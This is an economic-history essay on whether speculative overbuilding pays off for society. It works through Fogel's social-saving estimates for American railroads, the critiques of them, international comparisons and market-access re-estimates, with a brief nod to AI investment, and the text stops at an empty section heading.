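# Does speculative overbuilding of new technologies pay off for society? Railways, electricity and AI

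## What it means for overbuilding to pay off

Since the 1840s, investors have several times put more money into railways, and later into power systems and communications networks, than customers ever paid back. People often conclude that these booms were worth having because society kept the infrastructure, even though the investors lost money. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) gives the usual account of the British case, in which railway shares became absurdly expensive in the 1840s, some people lost everything they had invested, and Britain ended up with railways. Some people now make the same argument about spending on AI.

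Railways and electricity dominate the discussion because of their link to *general purpose technologies*, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions. Steam power is the textbook case, and the railway was one of the inventions it prompted. *Overbuilding* means building capacity that users won't pay enough for to cover its cost, either because there is too much of it or because it is built too early. For example, two railway lines between the same towns are overbuilt if there are only enough passengers for one. The *Edinburgh Review*, which Harford quotes on the British railway boom of the 1830s, complained that two, three or four rival lines often started at once. A *bubble* is a period when the prices of assets such as railway shares rise well above what their future earnings justify, then collapse. Bubbles and overbuilding often occur together,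 but either can occur without the other.

The *private return* is the investors' yearly gain as a percentage of what they put in. The *social return* is everyone's yearly gain, including the investors', as a percentage of the same sum. If a railway costs £100 and leaves its owners £5 a year after running costs, the private return is 5 percent. If its passengers and shippers also save £10 a year, the social return is 15 percent. *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) reports estimates by the economic historian Gary Hawke of roughly these returns for early British railways. So the claim about booms is at least partly right, because an investment can do badly for investors and still greatly benefit the country.

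A *spillover* is a gain or loss that falls on people other than the investor and the customer. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) gives the example of Sears, an American mail-order company. By 1897 its catalogue had 786 pages and perhaps 40,000 products, a scale that depended on quick, reliable delivery by rail. Sears was the railway's customer, but its shoppers also got cheaper goods, even if they never travelled by train.

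### Social saving

To value a technology like the railway, economic historians usually start from the *social saving*, which Robert Fogel devised in the early 1960s for his work on American railroads. It is the extra cost of doing what people did with the new technology in a given year by the next best means:

social saving = (old price − new price) × new quantity

Leunig gives the example of a million people who each pay $8 a year for something that cost $10 before the innovation. They save $2 each, or $2 million a year. Economists generally express this saving as a share of national income.

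The formula gives an upper limit because it uses the new quantity, which includes people who buy only because the price fell. Suppose 800,000 of the million buyers would have bought at $10, and the rest start buying at an even rate as the price drops. Then the 800,000 gain $2 each and the other 200,000 gain about $1 each on average, for a total of $1.8 million. This is the rise in *consumer surplus*, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

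The gap between the social saving and the rise in consumer surplus grows with the size of the price fall and with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one percent change in price. Leunig calculates that at an elasticity of −1, the rise in consumer surplus is 95 percent of the social saving when the price falls by 10 percent, 69 percent when it falls by half, and 26 percent when it falls by 90 percent. Railways cut some prices by about that much. For passenger travel in England and Wales in 1865, James Foreman-Peck put the fall in the cost of travel at 8 to 1 or more and the elasticity at −1.3. With a fall of 8 to 1 and that elasticity, the social saving is 4.5 times the rise in consumer surplus.

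Social saving is closely related to *total factor productivity*, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, mainly labour, capital and materials. A railway that carries twice the freight with the same crews, coal and track has doubled its total factor productivity. Crafts shows that the social saving, as a share of national income, equals the percentage rise in the industry's productivity times the industry's share of the economy. If moving goods by rail takes half the resources that moving them by water took, productivity has risen by 100 percent. With railway revenue at 5 percent of national income, the saving is also 5 percent of national income.

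Historians seldom have data on costs, so they use prices, which is safe only if prices cover costs. After a boom they may not. Suppose the thing that sells for $8 really costs $9 to provide, and shareholders absorb the difference. Buyers are still $2 million better off, but $1 million of that came from shareholders, so society as a whole has gained only $1 million. According to Crafts, Fogel's method assumes that railway capital earned a normal profit, the same as it would have earned elsewhere. Where railways earned more than that, Crafts would add the excess to the gain. Overbuilding produces a shortfall, which by the same reasoning should be subtracted.

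The formula leaves out spillovers, which push the other way. Crafts cites simulations in which the full economic benefit of better transport is as much as 50 percent larger than the benefit to its users, because cheaper transport lets firms grow and cluster together. That is a sizeable correction, but the simulations cover transport improvements in general, not specifically the surplus lines built in a boom.

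### Four comparisons

Any estimate of what a technology was worth needs a *counterfactual*, the world as it would have been without that technology. Four counterfactuals appear in arguments about railway booms, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

One comparison is with a world that lacks the technology entirely. Fogel compared the actual United States with one that had canals and wagons but no railroads. This is the right comparison for judging how much railways mattered, and the answer depends heavily on what other transport was available. If a railway had been only slightly cheaper than a canal and otherwise no different, it would have taken all the canal's traffic but added almost no value, so the fact that everybody used railways doesn't show how valuable they were. But a comparison with canals and wagons can't show whether a country needed 5,000 miles of track or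 20,000.

Overbuilding can also be judged against what the same money would have bought in a better-planned network. In *The World's First Railway System*, Casson designed an alternative to the British network, which had about 20,000 miles of route in 1914. According to *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016), Casson's version would have given equivalent service with 13,000 miles and cost about 25 percent less to build, saving around 15 percent of a year's national output. Odlyzko accepts the design but doubts that anybody would have built it, because it serves the traffic of 1914 and the private planners of the 1840s could not foresee even the traffic of the 1850s. Most informed people then also believed in "direct lines", straight routes between big cities that skipped the towns in between, and Odlyzko thinks a government planner would probably have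 built more of them.

Direct lines also illustrate a third comparison, with the same network built later. By the early 1850s people widely regarded them as costly mistakes. Yet modern high-speed lines between big cities follow much the same principle, and they can make sense because far more people travel now. At least some of the direct lines were simply built too early.

The final comparison is with the same technology built more slowly. In that case investors put in less each year, and the country has fewer lines at any given date because it lacks the ones that only a boom would have financed. Economists call those lines the *marginal capacity*. To use this comparison to show that overbuilding paid off, one has to show that the extra lines, and any years by which the boom sped up the rest, were worth more than they cost, not just that railways were better than stage coaches.

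### A worked example

Suppose a rail network costs 100 to build and yields society 20 a year, counting the owners' earnings, the savings to users and the spillovers. To compare future gains with a cost today, economists apply a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a gain counts for less with each year of delay. At 5 percent, 20 a year forever is worth 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 today, so society gains 300 after the cost of building. Now a rival company builds a parallel line for 50. It takes most of its passengers from the existing line and adds only 1 a year to society's gains. That 1 a year is worth 20 today, so society loses 30 on the parallel line.

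| | Cost | Gain per year | Value today at 5 percent | Net gain | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 100 | 20 | 400 | 300 | 20% |
| Rival line | 50 | 1 | 20 | −30 | 2% |
| Both together | 150 | 21 | 420 | 270 | 14% |

Measured as a whole, the system returns 14 percent, nearly three times the discount rate, with a net gain of 270. Both figures are correct, but they include a waste of 30 on the rival line, which the network's much larger gain outweighs. The country could build nine such lines and the total would still be positive. A large total gain therefore can't show that the excess paid off, because the total would be large with or without it.

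British railways resemble the bottom row of the table. In *How Good Was the Profitability of British Railways, 1870-1912?*, Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2009) added the social saving in 1890 (£141.4 million) to the companies' net revenue (£31.5 million) and divided by everything the companies had spent on capital (£603.8 million), which gives an average social return of 28.6 percent. The private return was about 5 percent, below their 5.75 percent estimate of the cost of capital, and they took the low profits as a sign that investment had been excessive. The high average social return is compatible with that reading, because the last thousand miles built could still have returned 10 percent, or nothing.

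In *Roads to Prosperity?*, Fernald (1997) separates the return on building the American road network from the return on adding to it. Across 29 sectors of the American economy from 1953 to 1989, those that used many vehicles had larger productivity gains when the country built roads faster. Road-building, chiefly the interstate highways, added about one percentage point more to yearly productivity growth before 1973 than after it. But Fernald could not rule out that additional roads built after the system was complete had only an ordinary return, or even zero. He explains that building one interstate network may be very productive, while building a second may not.

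How much a railway line adds depends on the transport already there. The economic historian Albert Fishlow found that the great trunk routes, despite their heavy traffic, accounted for only 8 percent of the social saving from American railroads, because they mostly ran where there were already good canals. Leunig concludes that the valuable lines were those that replaced expensive wagons. A line parallel to a working railway can be expected to add even less than the trunk routes did.

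Economists have since adapted Fogel's method to value parts of a network. *Evaluating Transportation Improvements Quantitatively* (Allen, Fuchs and Wong, 2025) calculates the gain from a small improvement to one stretch of road or rail as proportional to the traffic on it, assuming there is no congestion and firms gain nothing from being near each other. A 1 percent cut in the cost of using a stretch that carries goods worth 2 percent of national income would then make the country 0.02 percent better off. With congestion and clustering, the busiest stretches are not always the ones most worth improving.

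Overbuilding could still pay off. In the example, the rival line breaks even if it adds 2.5 a year instead of 1, and uncounted spillovers might make up the difference. Growth in traffic might too, but then the timing matters. Say the line adds 1 a year for twenty years and 4 a year after that. If the company builds it now, society still loses about 7. If the company waits the twenty years, society gains about 11 in today's terms. So heavy traffic on a line years later doesn't show that the company was right to build it when it did.

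A better reply for the defender is that society could not have had the network without the rival line. Perhaps only a mania could raise the 100, and it would inevitably waste the 50 too. Then the boom is worth 270, and the alternative is a network worth 300 that arrives some years late. Discounting reduces the 300 to 286 for a one-year delay, 272 for two years and 259 for three. So the boom comes out ahead if it brought the network forward by a little more than two years, which seems a modest requirement.

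It is more than it sounds, because the example assumes the network yields its full 20 from the start. Crafts notes that the gains from railways were small at first and grew as the lines carried more and ran more efficiently. The upper-bound estimates of the freight saving for England and Wales rise from 4.1 percent of national income in 1865 to 10.2 percent in 1890. If the network in the example yielded only 5 in its first year, a year's delay would leave society no worse off, because society would lose gains of 5 but save 5 in interest on the 100.

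## American railroads in 1890 and Fogel's social saving

Before the 1960s, few historians doubted that the United States owed its nineteenth-century growth to railroads. The economist Walt Rostow called their influence on the American economy "decisive", and the transport historian Christopher Savage thought that farming, industry and the settlement of the West could hardly have developed without them. The facts seemed to support this view. Atlanta was a spot in the wilderness until a railroad reached it. Chicago overtook St. Louis because it had better rail connections. Along the Mississippi, boats carried six times as much freight as railroads in the early 1850s, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats.

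Robert Fogel began his research expecting to confirm this view, according to the economic historian Lance Davis, who reviewed Fogel's book *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Fogel instead argued that railroads were useful but that the country could have grown almost as fast without them. He published the first results in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962).

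Fogel starts from the point that a tiny price advantage can win all the traffic. He imagines a Chicago merchant who sells wheat at 90 cents a bushel and makes 9 cents on it. If rail saves him 2 cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22 percent, so he and every other merchant switch to rail. Yet that saving on all the wheat shipped east and south in 1890 would have been only $3.3 million, about 0.03 percent of national income.

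### Long-distance farm freight

By 1890 the Midwest was growing 71 percent of the country's grain, while the Northeast produced only 36 percent of the wheat it needed. Grain and livestock went first to big Midwestern markets such as Chicago and Minneapolis, and then to about ninety cities in the East and South. Fogel asked whether this second leg depended on railroads. He estimated what it would have cost to ship the wheat, corn, beef and pork that made the trip in 1890, about 15.7 million tons, between the same cities without a railroad.

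If wagons had been the only alternative to railroads in 1890, shipping wheat and corn would have cost nearly $2.9 billion more. Moving a ton one mile cost less than a cent by rail and about 25 cents by wagon, and about 12.7 million tons of the two grains travelled some 900 miles. Adding livestock and road upkeep brings the extra cost to about $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product (GNP, roughly national income), which was then about $12 billion.

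All the Midwestern markets were on navigable water, and so were 39 of the 43 most important destinations, though seven of those were on waterways that railroad competition had put out of use. Water was also cheaper per mile. Shipping wheat from Chicago to New York cost 0.139 cents per ton-mile by water and 0.523 cents by rail. Fogel drew thirty routes at random and found that the average trip was 1,574 miles by water and 926 by rail, but the longer distance didn't offset the lower rate. On freight charges alone, shipping everything by water would have been $38 million cheaper.

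Shippers used railroads anyway because water had other costs, and Fogel put a figure on each of them.

| Item | Extra cost without railroads, 1890 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost or damaged | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Holding larger stocks, because boats were slow and routes closed in winter | 48 |
| Wagon haulage to cities away from water | 20 |
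| Building costs of waterways that taxes had covered | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

The largest and most ingenious item is the cost of slow boats and frozen canals, which earlier writers had treated as decisive objections to water transport without measuring either. Fogel reasoned that a merchant can make up for slow delivery by keeping more in stock. If boats took a month longer than trains and the routes closed for five months, eastern cities would need to stock an extra six months of shipments, worth about $297 million. Interest on that at 6 percent comes to $18 million a year, and storage adds $30 million.

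The total of $70 million is about 0.6 percent of GNP, which Fogel rounded to "about 1 per cent". He tried to err against his own conclusion. For example, he counted five months' extra stock as a cost of using canals, which close in winter. This overstates the cost, because the harvest has to be stored through the winter anyway and a closed canal mostly changes where the grain is kept. He also calculated that if the railroads had carried everything free, the saving would still have been only $158 million, or 1.3 percent of GNP.

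Fogel set out a linear programming method for finding the cheapest pattern of shipments with and without railroads, but Davis points out that Fogel never solved the problem. He relied instead on averages and on his own judgement of what the solution would look like. This gap probably doesn't matter much, because even free railroads would have changed the result very little.

### Local farm freight

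Shipping crops from farms to Midwestern markets was a harder case for Fogel, because the alternative to a train was often a wagon. He made two estimates, which he called alpha and beta, of the saving from railroads on these local shipments.

Alpha applies the social saving formula directly. It is the extra cost of using wagons and boats to move all the crops that went by rail. Fogel calculated it from a sample of counties in the Northeast and got 2.5 percent of GNP, or 2.8 percent after adding indirect costs like those in the table. But alpha includes journeys nobody would have made. Corn sold for about $13 a ton in Chicago, so at 25 cents per ton-mile, a 52-mile wagon trip would have cost as much as the corn was worth.

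Fogel's beta estimate is based on the value of land. He assumed that farming would have stopped on any land more than 40 miles from navigable water. Society's loss there can't exceed what the land earned, since the farmers, horses and ploughs could have gone to work elsewhere. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) break the estimate down in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. The land beyond 40 miles earned about $154 million a year in rent, and extra transport costs on the remaining land came to at most $94 million, for a total of $248 million, or 2.1 percent of GNP. When Donaldson and Hornbeck remeasured the distant land with modern mapping software, they got $181 million instead of $154 million, a small error given that Fogel worked by hand in the early 1960s.

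Fogel then asked what Americans would have built without railroads. Using detailed maps and checking gradients as a canal engineer would, he laid out 37 new canals totaling 5,000 miles. He used to joke that he was the most ambitious canal builder in history, according to the Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013). Three quarters of the lost land value was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas, so a fairly small extension of the existing network could reach most of it. He also assumed that the country would have improved more of its roads.

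| Local farm freight, percent of GNP | Direct costs | With indirect costs | After new canals and better roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Beta | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The alpha figure of 1.2 percent plus 0.6 percent for long-distance freight gives a social saving of 1.8 percent of GNP, or $214 million, for all farm freight.

### All freight, and Fishlow's larger figure

Fogel extrapolated from his farm figures to cover coal, timber, manufactures and all other freight, a step Leunig calls rather crude. Even on the alpha basis, the resulting social saving was at most 4.7 percent of GNP in 1890, excluding passengers. This figure made Fogel famous, but he worked out well under half of it in detail.

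Readers often express the result as a delay in income growth. Davis writes that without railroads the United States would not have reached its January 1890 income until the end of March. But in the 1962 article, Fogel derived that three-month delay from a saving of 1 percent, which covered only long-distance farm freight. At the same rate, a saving of 4.7 percent would mean a delay of about fourteen months, which is still modest for what many people considered the most important invention of the century.

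Albert Fishlow worked on the same question independently, with the same method, mainly for 1859. His estimate for 1890 was about twice Fogel's, a difference of around $0.6 billion. Leunig attributes the gap to how they treated the data, above all how they estimated the cost of transport that never took place, for which there is no single right answer. Given this gap, either estimate should be taken only as a rough size. The railroads were probably worth between a twentieth and a tenth of national income, before any of the corrections below.

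Fishlow and Fogel agreed about which lines were worth most. Rail replacing wagons accounts for 85 percent of the saving in Fogel's alpha estimate, which fits with the small share Fishlow gave to the trunk lines.

### Prices and costs

The economic historian Peter McClelland objected in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History* (1968) that Fogel had used prices where he needed costs.

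Fogel's figure would be too low if railroads charged more than their costs, because rail would then have been cheaper than its rates implied. It would also be too low if canals charged less than their costs, and too high if they charged more.

Fogel replied in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (Fogel, 1979). He estimated that if railroads had cut their rates to the cost of carrying an extra ton, and shippers had sent more freight in response, the farm saving would have risen from 1.78 to 1.93 percent of GNP. Canals clearly did charge too little to pay for themselves. In 1889 the state and private canals earned only 1.3 percent of what they had cost to build. Fogel had already allowed for this with the $18 million in his table, and he added that New York's canals had paid off more than 90 percent of their capital cost by 1882, with interest at 6 percent. This objection seems to have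 been important in principle but to have changed the estimate little, at least for farm goods.

### What water transport would have cost

Fogel assumed that boats could have carried the railroads' freight at 1890 water rates. McClelland doubted this because canals might have become congested or new ones might have been harder to dig. Longinotti's *Going Beyond Social Savings* (2012) makes the same objection for Britain, where waterways carried 40 million tons in 1905 and railways carried 460 million. Britain's narrow canals could not have carried all the railway freight without charging higher rates.

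American waterways had more spare capacity. Fogel found only one likely bottleneck, the Erie Canal, which carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and could have carried 10 million. In his reply he cited Fishlow's point that canal traffic doubled between 1859 and 1863 and freight rates ended up almost where they had started. He also calculated that if his hypothetical canals had cost twice as much as he thought, the farm saving would have risen from 1.8 to 1.9 percent of GNP. If critics were right that some of his rivers were too shallow, and the country had needed another 5,000 miles of canal beside them, the saving would have risen by another 0.1 percent of GNP.

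The economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz have a different reason for thinking that water transport would have been more expensive without railroads. They argue that competition from railroads restrained dock workers' unions, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) explains. Cargo had to change vessels at places like New Orleans and New York, where the unions could raise the cost of the whole route. Freight handlers at these points earned two to three times as much as others did. When railroads gave shippers an alternative, some New Orleans unions changed their rules so that work went 20 percent faster. Holmes and Schmitz didn't calculate a new total for the social saving, but they expected it to be much larger than 5 percent.

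Fogel answered part of this by noting that 4,749 boats worked the New York canals at the start of 1883, with almost as many owners, so the boatmen could hardly have formed a monopoly. He also argued that monopoly pricing mostly moves income from one group to another. High wages on the docks are such a transfer, but the evidence from New Orleans also concerns slow work, which wastes labour. Holmes and Schmitz give no total, so it is hard to say how far this should raise Fogel's figure.

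Paul David raised a puzzle about Fogel's hypothetical canals in a 1969 review of his book. The canals cut the social saving by so much, and cost so little, that they imply a social return of more than 50 percent a year. Real canals earned almost nothing for their owners in 1889, although by then they were competing with railroads. Fogel could reply that the return would still be more than 25 percent if the canals cost twice as much, and that a large social return is compatible with poor profits. But that doesn't explain who would have built them. Fogel placed his canals knowing where the farms were in 1890, while a canal company in 1850 would not have known where the best land in Nebraska would be. Odlyzko found much the same problem with Casson's ideal British network. Donaldson and Hornbeck also estimate a much smaller benefit from the same canals.

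### Demand that responds to price

The social saving assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the old price. In 1972 Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton showed that this was badly wrong for rail passengers, whose price elasticity of demand was about −1. Leunig gives a formula for the size of the error. Call the ratio of the old price to the new price R and the elasticity e, and suppose that e is the same at every price. Then:

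rise in consumer surplus ÷ social saving = (R^(1+e) − 1) ÷ ((1+e) × (R − 1))

The formula comes from setting the new price and the new quantity both to 1, which makes the social saving R − 1. The rise in consumer surplus is the area to the left of the demand curve between prices of 1 and R, which is (R^(1+e) − 1) ÷ (1+e). Dividing that area by the social saving gives the formula. When e is −1, it becomes ln(R) ÷ (R − 1).

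| Fall in price | R | Elasticity −0.5 | Elasticity −1 | Elasticity −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.11 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Half | 2 | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| 75 percent | 4 | 67% | 46% | 25% |
| 90 percent | 10 | 48% | 26% | 10% |

The overstatement is therefore worst for the inventions that people most want to measure.

Fogel accepted the criticism in 1979. He reported that at an elasticity of −1, his farm saving falls by 28 percent, which would take it from 1.8 to about 1.3 percent of GNP. Fishlow's freight saving falls by 48 percent, and Boyd and Walton's passenger saving by 45 percent. The correction is much larger for the comparison with wagons. At a price ratio of 25 to 1 and an elasticity of −1, consumer surplus is only 13 percent of the social saving, and the loss of $4 billion shrinks to about $540 million, or 4.5 percent of GNP. The estimate of a third of national income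 therefore reflected the absurdity of hauling Kansas wheat to New York by wagon more than what Americans would have lost without railroads.

Leunig thinks that Fogel could easily have calculated consumer surplus but didn't because he wanted to show that railroads weren't indispensable. An upper limit suits that purpose, because if it is small, the true figure must be small too. Somebody who wants to show that railroads repaid their cost needs a lower limit, and so can't simply borrow Fogel's figure.

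### Economies of scale

David's main objection was that cheap transport can lower production costs as well as freight bills. A factory that can sell to the whole country can grow, and if large factories produce more cheaply than small ones, its costs fall. The social saving excludes this fall in production costs. David suggested that the full benefit could be ten times as large as the social saving.

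Leunig agrees with the principle but notes that David named no industries in which this had happened. Fogel responded by asking how strong the effect could be. Economists measure it with a scale coefficient, the percentage by which output rises when a producer uses 1 percent more of every input. A coefficient of 1 means size brings no advantage. Fogel estimated a coefficient of 1.06 for Southern plantations, estimates for American manufacturing in the 1950s ranged from 1.04 to 1.13, and the economist Edward Denison put the limit at about 1.2.

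Agriculture illustrates what these coefficients imply. Fogel calculated that without railroads, $214 million of resources would have moved from agriculture into transport, leaving agriculture at 93.1 percent of its actual size. With a coefficient of 1.06, the loss of scale would have cost farming roughly another $13 million, about 0.1 percent of GNP. With a coefficient of 1.2, it would have cost about 0.3 percent of GNP, which is still far less than ten times the social saving.

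Fogel thought steel was the best case for David. Railroads bought large amounts of Bessemer steel, which big plants could make cheaply. Without that demand, the country might have had to rely on small open-hearth furnaces and pay more. Fogel estimated that the saving was at most $7 million in 1890, or 0.06 percent of GNP.

These answers work well for farms and steelworks but less well for companies like Sears. If the country had relied on canals instead of railroads, Sears would have been a different kind of business, not just a slightly smaller one, and a scale coefficient can't capture that difference.

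### Changes in the structure of the economy

The formula also treats the structure of the economy as fixed. It values the journeys that people made in 1890 and leaves out any effect railroads had in moving workers from farms into factories, or industry from one region to another. In the 1962 article, Fogel conceded that a saving as small as a quarter of 1 percent of national income could in theory have ended the Midwest's farm surpluses, but he argued that the country could have grown about as fast with its farms in different places.

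Longinotti's case study of the chemical company Brunner Mond supports Fogel's view for Britain. The company's yearly intake of raw materials grew to more than 1.1 million tons by 1914. Longinotti concludes that industry could have developed without railways, but that most of it would have had to move to the coast.

Rostow had claimed more specifically that railroads created the modern coal, iron and engineering industries by buying from them. Fogel tested this claim in two other essays in the 1964 book. According to Davis, railroads accounted for about 17 percent of the growth in iron output in the two decades before the Civil War, less than 5 percent for coal, and under 3 percent for manufacturing as a whole.

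Jeffrey Williamson tried to account for structural change with a model in which prices, wages and output in every sector adjust to one another, and he found large long-run effects. Fogel replied that these effects nearly vanish if one values the saving at 1890 prices instead of 1870 prices. Leunig knows of no other economic historian who has estimated a social saving with this kind of model, so the question of structural change is still mostly open.

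### Other countries

Economic historians soon applied Fogel's method elsewhere. The figures below come from a survey by Leunig, who adjusted some of the original results so that all rest on Fogel's assumption that demand doesn't respond to price.

| Country | Year | Social saving, percent of national income |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Fogel) | 1890 | 4.7 |
| Spain | 1878 | 7.5 |
| Spain | 1912 | 11 |
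| Mexico | 1910 | roughly 20 to 40 |
| Brazil | 1913 | roughly 20 to 40 |
| Russia | 1907 | 4.6 |
| Colombia | 1924 | 4.8 |
| China | 1933 | 0.5 |

Railways seem to have been worth most where the alternatives were worst. The United States and northern Europe already had canals. Mexico and Brazil had few, so railways there replaced mules and carts. The estimates for both countries are close to the third of national income that Fogel calculated for an America with only wagons. The elasticity correction is also largest for these countries, so the real gap between Brazil and the United States was probably narrower than in the table.

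Russia, Colombia and China gained less from railways than one would expect of poor countries with few canals. Leunig suggests that they may have built too few lines, so that railways were valuable per mile but carried little in total. They may also have had good rivers and coastal shipping, or flat country where carts were cheap. Their railways may have run badly, or governments may have restricted trade. To help separate these explanations, he suggests that historians also report the saving per mile of track.

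A more basic problem is that nobody designed the studies to be compared. Each author studied one country in a convenient year, and the choice of year matters because railways became more valuable as traffic grew, as the two Spanish figures show. The cost of the alternative to railways is as uncertain abroad as it was for Fogel and Fishlow. Summerhill's second estimate for Brazil is half his first because he used a different but equally defensible cost for freight without railways.

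A different method can reverse the ranking of countries. *Railroad Impact in Backward Economies* (Herranz-Loncán, 2006) used growth accounting, which adds up how much a technology contributed to output growth over time. It found that railways contributed less to growth in Spain than in the United Kingdom, although Spain's social saving was larger.

One of these studies, Summerhill's *Big Social Savings in a Small Laggard Economy* (2005), bears directly on overbuilding. Summerhill estimated the social rate of return on Brazil's railways, whose gains were among the largest on record, and concluded that the country had not invested too much in them. He also found that the government could have gained more by distributing its railway subsidies differently.

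### Which world Fogel compared

Fogel compared the actual economy with one that had no railroads, not one with fewer railroads or railroads built later. In an earlier book, on the Union Pacific, he had asked whether that single line was worth building when it was built.

The social saving would be a poor tool for detecting overbuilding. It depends on how many tons moved and at what price, so a second line that takes half the traffic of the first leaves it unchanged. Surplus lines can even raise it. The railroads that carried wheat east from Chicago ran a cartel, and when it broke down they fought rate wars. Lower rates raise the social saving at the shareholders' expense.

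## American railroads re-estimated with market access

Fogel had to work from state averages and paper maps. Economists now have digitized railroad maps and county census records, and several have used them to compare counties that got a railroad with those that did not. These comparisons can't measure the gain to the whole country, even though they seem the most direct way to measure what railroads did.

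Suppose two counties each produce 100 a year. A railroad reaches the first, and a flour mill that produces 10 moves there from the second. The first county now produces 110 and the second 90, a difference of 20, but their combined output is still 200, so comparing the counties overstates the railroad's benefit. The comparison can also understate it. If farmers in the second county can now haul wheat to a station just across the county line, both counties gain, and the difference between them is smaller than the total gain.

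Comparing larger regions would help if the effects stayed local, because the mill would then move within a region. But the railroads formed one network, so a new line in Iowa could affect mills in New York. Donaldson and Hornbeck argue that regions large enough to contain the effects would be too large to compare. Railroad companies may also have built where they expected growth, so some of the growth near railroads might have happened without them.

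### Market access

Donaldson and Hornbeck instead measure how much the entire network changed each county's opportunities to trade, whether or not any track ran through it. A county's *market access* is the number of people it can trade with, where people count for less the more it costs to reach them. For a county o, the formula is:

market access of o = sum, over every other county d, of (population of d ÷ τ^θ)

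Here τ (tau) is the cost of goods from o delivered to d, divided by their price in o. If a ton of goods is worth $40 in o and costs $10 to ship to d, τ is 1.25. A higher exponent θ (theta) means that trade falls more sharply as shipping gets more expensive.

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) extended the method from farming to factories. They estimated θ at 3.05 and the average price of a ton of goods at $38.70. Following the earlier study, they assumed that moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon, and that each transfer on or off a train or boat cost 50 cents a ton. They used these rates to calculate the cheapest route between every pair of counties.

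Suppose county A can trade only with county B, which is 200 miles away and has 100,000 people. The table applies Hornbeck and Rotemberg's numbers to three ways of shipping goods between them.

| Route | Freight per ton | τ | A's market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagon all the way | $46.20 | 2.19 | 9,100 |
| Railroad with a station in A | $2.26 | 1.06 | 84,100 |
| Railroad that stops 20 miles short of A, then wagon | $6.75 | 1.17 | 61,200 |

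In the last row, A has no track, but it gets about 70 percent of the improvement its own station would bring. A study that compared counties with and without track would have counted A as unaffected by the railroad. A railroad between A and B also raises B's market access, from 1,800 to 16,800 if A has 20,000 people.

A railroad can also hurt a county. A river port that was once the only outlet for nearby farmers loses some of their business when they can ship elsewhere. The full formula accounts for this by giving less weight to people who have many other places to trade with.

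### Farmland and Fogel's canals

Donaldson and Hornbeck first used market access to value farmland. If a county becomes a better place to farm, workers and capital can move in until they earn no more there than elsewhere, but the amount of land is fixed. In the long run, the gain therefore goes to landowners through higher land prices. Donaldson and Hornbeck compared changes in farmland values between 1870 and 1890 with changes in market access, then used the relationship to predict what the land would have been worth without railroads.

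Much of the change in a county's market access came from distant track, which companies are unlikely to have laid because of that county's prospects. The estimated effect held up when Donaldson and Hornbeck controlled for track in the county itself. Counties on navigable water had less to gain from railroads, and an estimate based only on that difference was larger.

In their published 2016 paper, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing all railroads would have cut the value of American farmland in 1890 by 60 percent. At the interest rate Fogel used, 7.91 percent, all the country's farmland was worth about $642 million a year, or 5.35 percent of GNP. Sixty percent of that is 3.2 percent of GNP, only a little more than the 2.7 percent Fogel found for farm goods with poorer data and a different method. But Donaldson and Hornbeck's method could not have produced a large estimate, because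 losing all farmland would have cost only 5.35 percent of GNP.

The two studies differ much more on what could have replaced the railroads. Fogel thought his hypothetical canals would have made up 30 percent of the loss on local farm freight. When Donaldson and Hornbeck imitated his approach in their 2013 version, counting only the distance from land to the nearest water or rail route, they got 31 percent. When they used market access instead, the canals made up only 13 percent of the loss. Fogel's canals would have put much of the Midwest within 40 miles of water, but in 1890 the average farmer hauled crops only about 10 miles to a railroad, and wagons cost more per mile than trains or boats. Better country roads would have made up 20 percent of the loss, but most of that benefit was available with railroads too.

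They also tested Holmes and Schmitz's point about dock workers. If waterways had charged more without railroads to compete with, the loss would have been 22 percent larger, but still about 4 percent of GNP.

### Factories

Hornbeck and Rotemberg digitized the manufacturing censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880, which give revenue, wages, materials and capital for each industry in each county. They used the 1,802 counties with figures for all three years. For each county, they subtracted the cost of materials, labour and capital from revenue and called the difference *county productivity*.

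This is a total, whereas total factor productivity is a ratio. BFI's *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (2020), a research brief from the University of Chicago, explains the difference with two workers. Amy has a high ratio of output to time but works for only a minute or so. Sally has a lower ratio, but she works all afternoon and nets her employer a total of 60 units, six times as much as Amy.

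Counties whose market access rose by one standard deviation (24 percent) more than other counties' saw their productivity grow by 20 percentage points more. Their revenue rose by 19 percent, spending on materials by 18, on labour by 20 and on capital by 16. Since revenue and inputs grew at about the same rate, factories did not become much better at turning inputs into output. About 17 of the 20 percentage points came from using more inputs, and the remaining 3 or 4 were too small to distinguish from zero.

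The number of factories rose by 17 percent, while their average size barely changed. This fits poorly with David's argument that cheap transport brought gains by letting factories grow larger. Farming and manufacturing both expanded, and counties did not shift from the first to the second, as accounts in which the railroad industrialized the country might suggest.

Most of the checks support the finding. Hornbeck and Rotemberg controlled for the track in each county and within 40 miles of it, which reduced the estimated effect from 20 to 14 percent. When they used only the fact that counties on water had less to gain from railroads, the estimate was 22 percent, though the data were compatible with anything from 3 to 44 percent. Counties that gained market access had not been growing faster beforehand.

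### Why expansion can be worth more than it costs

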